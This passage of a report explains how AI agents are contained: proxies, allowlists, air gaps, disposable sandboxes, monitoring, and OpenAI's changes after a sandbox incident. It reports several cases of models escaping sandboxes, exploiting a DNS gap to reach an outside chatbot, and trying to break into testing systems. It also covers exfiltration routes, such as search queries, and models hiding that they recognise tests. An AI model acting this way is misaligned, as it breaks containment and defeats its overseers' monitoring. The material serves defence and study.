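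Anthropic fixed the leak by checking each request's credentials as well as its destination. Each Cowork virtual machine receives its own session token. A proxy inside the machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere.

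The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, so the check is better suited to an agent that follows a malicious instruction than to one that has already taken over the machine.

An allowlist may also leave some routes uncovered. In Anthropic's government product, the allowlist does not cover web searches or connectors, which link the agent to services such as email. Pluto Security, a company that examined Cowork, found that its allowlist does not cover web searches either. An agent can send data out in a search query. Administrators can turn web search off, but the agent then loses an important way of finding information. An empty allowlist limits the agent even more, because the agent can no longer install software packages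 or fetch web pages.

### Air gaps and one-way links

An air-gapped machine has no network connection to the outside world. An agent on it therefore cannot use any function that an approved domain would provide, including those the operator did not know about. The operator has to copy in software and documentation beforehand, and these copies go out of date.

A one-way link is less strict. It uses hardware that carries data in only one direction, for example a transmitter on one side connected to a receiver on the other, with no return channel. If the link points inwards, the operator can send the agent new files, but the agent has no network route for sending anything back. The operator also gets no confirmation that the files arrived, so they may have to send them more than once.

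The agent's work still has to leave the sandbox. A person can inspect it and carry it across, or a second link can accept only a narrow format, such as a test score. Both follow Lampson's easier option of limiting the leak. They suit an agent that produces one report a day better than one that exchanges messages with a programmer every minute.

### Disposable machines and separate hardware

Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it could not save data during one call and release it in the next. Disposable machines apply this rule to agents. In the cloud version of Cowork, each session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. These sandboxes share no state, so an agent cannot leave a program in one for a later agent to find.

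Users lose some convenience with cloud sessions. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* warns that working files disappear after the session unless Claude has delivered them to the user. Cloud sessions also cannot use files on the user's computer while the desktop app is closed.

Some of what the agent has learned remains after the machine is destroyed. Claude shares memory between a user's chats and cloud tasks, so information from either can carry over to the other. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions saved in this kind of lasting memory would load each time the agent starts. Turning memory off avoids the problem, but the user then has to repeat preferences and background information.

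Separate hardware removes the shared components that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages. It costs more than sharing, but an operator could save some money by letting tasks that are already allowed to exchange data share a machine.

### How Claude Cowork divides its controls

Cowork originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for that version. Two are outside the guest operating system's kernel, so they should still work if the agent gains root access inside the virtual machine. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic kept minimal because it relies mainly on the outer two.

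The hypervisor and the computer's keychain, which holds the user's credentials, are outside the virtual machine. The limits on system calls and the separate user account for each session are inside it, where an agent with root access could remove them. The user chooses which folders the virtual machine can see and whether the agent may only read the files in them, read and change them, or also delete them.

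Outer controls can also fail. In the SharedRoot attack described earlier, root access in the guest was enough to read files far outside the chosen folders.

Cowork has run in the cloud by default since July 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), although some existing users can still run it locally. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes both versions.

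| | On the user's computer | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | In a local virtual machine | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Where the harness runs | On the computer, outside the virtual machine | In the same sandbox as the commands |
| Network limits | The virtual machine's own filtering | A proxy outside the sandbox, which the agent cannot reconfigure |
| Credentials | In the computer's keychain | Session tokens in the sandbox; connector tokens outside it |
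| The user's files | In the chosen folders | In the chosen folders, through the desktop app |

An escape from the cloud version endangers Anthropic's infrastructure more than the user's computer. With this version, Anthropic's servers also process any local files the agent opens, which some organisations may not accept.

Neither sandbox covers everything Cowork can do. Harmonic quotes Anthropic's warning that computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a user's programs directly, "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications."

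### OpenAI's changes after July

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face incident was drastic. It blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research sandboxes and removed Artifactory from them. In August, OpenAI announced longer-term changes:

- Network limits: high-risk tasks may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though some may use a service that supplies cached web content. Separate firewalls enforce the limits, and tasks cannot change them.
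- Confined execution: high-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another around the wider group of machines.
- Automated testing: OpenAI's own models regularly look for flaws in the software, the supporting services and the configuration.
- Alerting: new sensors look for attempts to gain privileges, and decoys raise an alarm if an agent touches them.
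- Monitoring: automated systems read the models' reasoning and actions, and alert staff at any hour to the most serious problems.

The network limits soon proved incomplete. On 20 September, an internal model doing an ordinary search task found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and contacted an outside chatbot, according to 机器之心. A month later, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now practise searching and browsing on an offline imitation of the web.

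OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. OpenAI can fix the flaws found in these tests, but the results are also a reason to plan for further escapes.

The changes delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Monitoring increases the computing power needed during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

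### Detection and response

Detection gives a defender a chance to stop an attacker before it succeeds, as the earlier formula showed. It also limits the damage after an escape. If data can leave at a rate *r* and the defender takes time *t* to notice the leak and stop it, the loss is at most

*r* × *t*

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem. If the teams on call cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. In that hour, an agent with a 10-megabyte-per-second connection could send out 36 gigabytes. At one kilobyte per second, it could send only 3.6 megabytes. Small secrets would still be the hardest to protect, as they are with side channels, because 3.6 megabytes is enough for more than 100,000 keys of 32 bytes each.

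OpenAI has also worked on stopping agents faster. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that for research tasks, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training and testing task that used tools. It now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). One part of the system examines the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes suspicious cases on for further review, as Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) explains. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its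 security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI improved its detection methods with knowledge of the incident, and an unfamiliar attack could be harder to recognise.

Ordinary security alerts can catch agents too. UK AISI describes a model given a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

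#### What isolation hides

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for suspicious behaviour. It cannot monitor programs inside Cowork's local virtual machine, because the isolation that contains the agent also blocks the security software. The software registers everything the agent does as the activity of one hypervisor process. It cannot monitor cloud sessions either, since they run on Anthropic's computers.

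Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. An operator could put monitoring software inside the guest, though an agent with root access might disable it. A monitor outside the guest is harder to tamper with but captures less, mainly network traffic and requests to other services.

#### Models that recognise tests

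Developers usually test a monitor by giving models opportunities to misbehave and counting how often the monitor detects it. The results are less informative if a model can recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

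If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the monitor has no bad behaviour to catch, and the model's output will rarely reveal why it behaved well. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that more capable models are also likely to hide their awareness better. A test in which the monitor flags nothing is therefore weak evidence that it would catch the same model in real use. Limits on credentials and network access are less exposed to this problem, because a model can't use a key it doesn't have, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

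### Accepting more access

Some operators accept a larger possible loss because the agent can do more work. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now gives that access routinely and reports that its developers are more productive. It argues that as agents take on work that once needed a whole team, companies give up more by not using them. Anthropic still wants a firm limit on the damage, and in April it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

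Anthropic also found that a strict rule can provide less protection than it seems to. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each command that changed files or used the network, and users approved about 93% of the requests. They read the requests less carefully as they saw more of them. A sandbox that let the agent work freely inside set limits reduced requests by 84%.

Harmonic Security, which sells security services to companies that use such tools, recommends tight limits on Cowork for most businesses and a more open setup for teams with less sensitive data. The open setup lets employees use browsers and install add-ons, and relies more on detection and response than on prevention. Harmonic also considers a complete ban reasonable in regulated industries, but warns that employees may then turn to personal accounts, where the company's restrictions do not apply.
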